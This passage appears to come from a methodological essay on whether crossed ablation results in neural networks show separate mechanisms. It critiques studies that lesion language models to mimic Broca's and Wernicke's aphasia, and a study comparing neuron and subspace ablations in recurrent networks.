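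Chance can also produce an apparent double dissociation. *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much* describes a network that shows them despite having a single mechanism, and attributes them to the tails of a bell curve. If researchers try enough random lesions, some will happen to hurt one task more and some the other, and reporting only the two extremes creates a double dissociation. Testing the chosen lesions on new prompts does not fully solve this, because a lesion that happens to hurt one task more will probably do so on new prompts too. A better test is to make many random lesions, select the two with the most opposed effects, and check whether the lesions under study show a stronger double dissociation than that pair.

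The cognitive scientist Nick Chater concludes that double dissociation, as an abstract principle, cannot reliably uncover cognitive structure, and that each inference needs to be judged on its merits alongside other evidence. This seems right for ablations too. A crossed pattern is good evidence against uniform damage, but whether it shows that the ablated parts have separate roles depends on how the researchers found the lesions and what they measured.

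### Artificial aphasia

Two recent studies lesioned language models and compared the results with aphasia, the loss of language after brain damage. *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) searched 11 models for attention heads whose ablation makes a story resemble patients' speech. Speech in Broca's aphasia is broken and ungrammatical, while speech in Wernicke's aphasia is fluent but makes little sense. A search counted as successful if a classifier trained mainly on patients' transcripts gave the target type a probability above 0.5.

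The search succeeded in 54 of 66 cases, but this may not mean that the models contain separate parts for grammar and meaning. The classifier divides its probability among five classes, so no text can score above 0.5 for both "Broca" and "Wernicke". A lesion that succeeds as one type therefore cannot also succeed as the other on the same text.

The study's other results indicate mostly general damage. When the two kinds of lesion were compared, a median of 54% of the heads in the smaller lesion were also in the other one. If ablating a head made a text more Broca-like, it usually made the text more Wernicke-like too (median rank correlation 0.93). On other prompts, the lesioned models answered a median of 4 out of 15 short questions correctly, while the intact models answered 8.5. The targeted type of aphasia appeared in only 1 of 184 answers to new prompts. Removing the direction associated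 with the targeted aphasia undid 53 of the 54 lesions, but removing a random direction undid almost as many (50 or 51), and in most cases the model produced scrambled text instead of normal speech.

In *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models*, Roll, Kries and colleagues (2026) scored each answer for 21 symptoms separately, so finding one symptom didn't rule out others, and an answer could also have none. They also varied the amount of damage by zeroing 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of a weight matrix in five models with about a billion parameters each.

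Damage to MLPs was slightly more severe than damage to attention, causing at least one symptom in 59.4% of answers compared with 56.8%. MLP damage led more often to vague or off-topic text, while attention damage had relatively more effect on fluency and word forms. This difference in symptoms remained when Roll and colleagues compared lesions that caused similar numbers of symptoms, so unequal severity does not explain it. However, the difference was small, and a difference between two broad kinds of component does not show that any one head or MLP has a specific role.

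A crossed ablation can also fail because the researcher ablated the wrong kind of unit. Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, trained recurrent networks on 11 simple cognitive tasks and looked for a double dissociation between two unrelated ones. In networks with tanh neurons, ablating the neurons most active in each task did not separate the two tasks (the dissociation index was 0.00). Ablating subspaces, which are combinations of directions that may each involve every neuron, partly separated them, with an index of 0.37 when the directions had to be perpendicular and 0.47 when they did not.

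Saha and colleagues found these subspaces by training a transformation so that each subspace held enough information for one task. They tested the ablations on new data, but a search this flexible might find some separation almost anywhere. Running it on two arbitrary halves of a single task would show how large an index it can produce when there are no separate roles to find.
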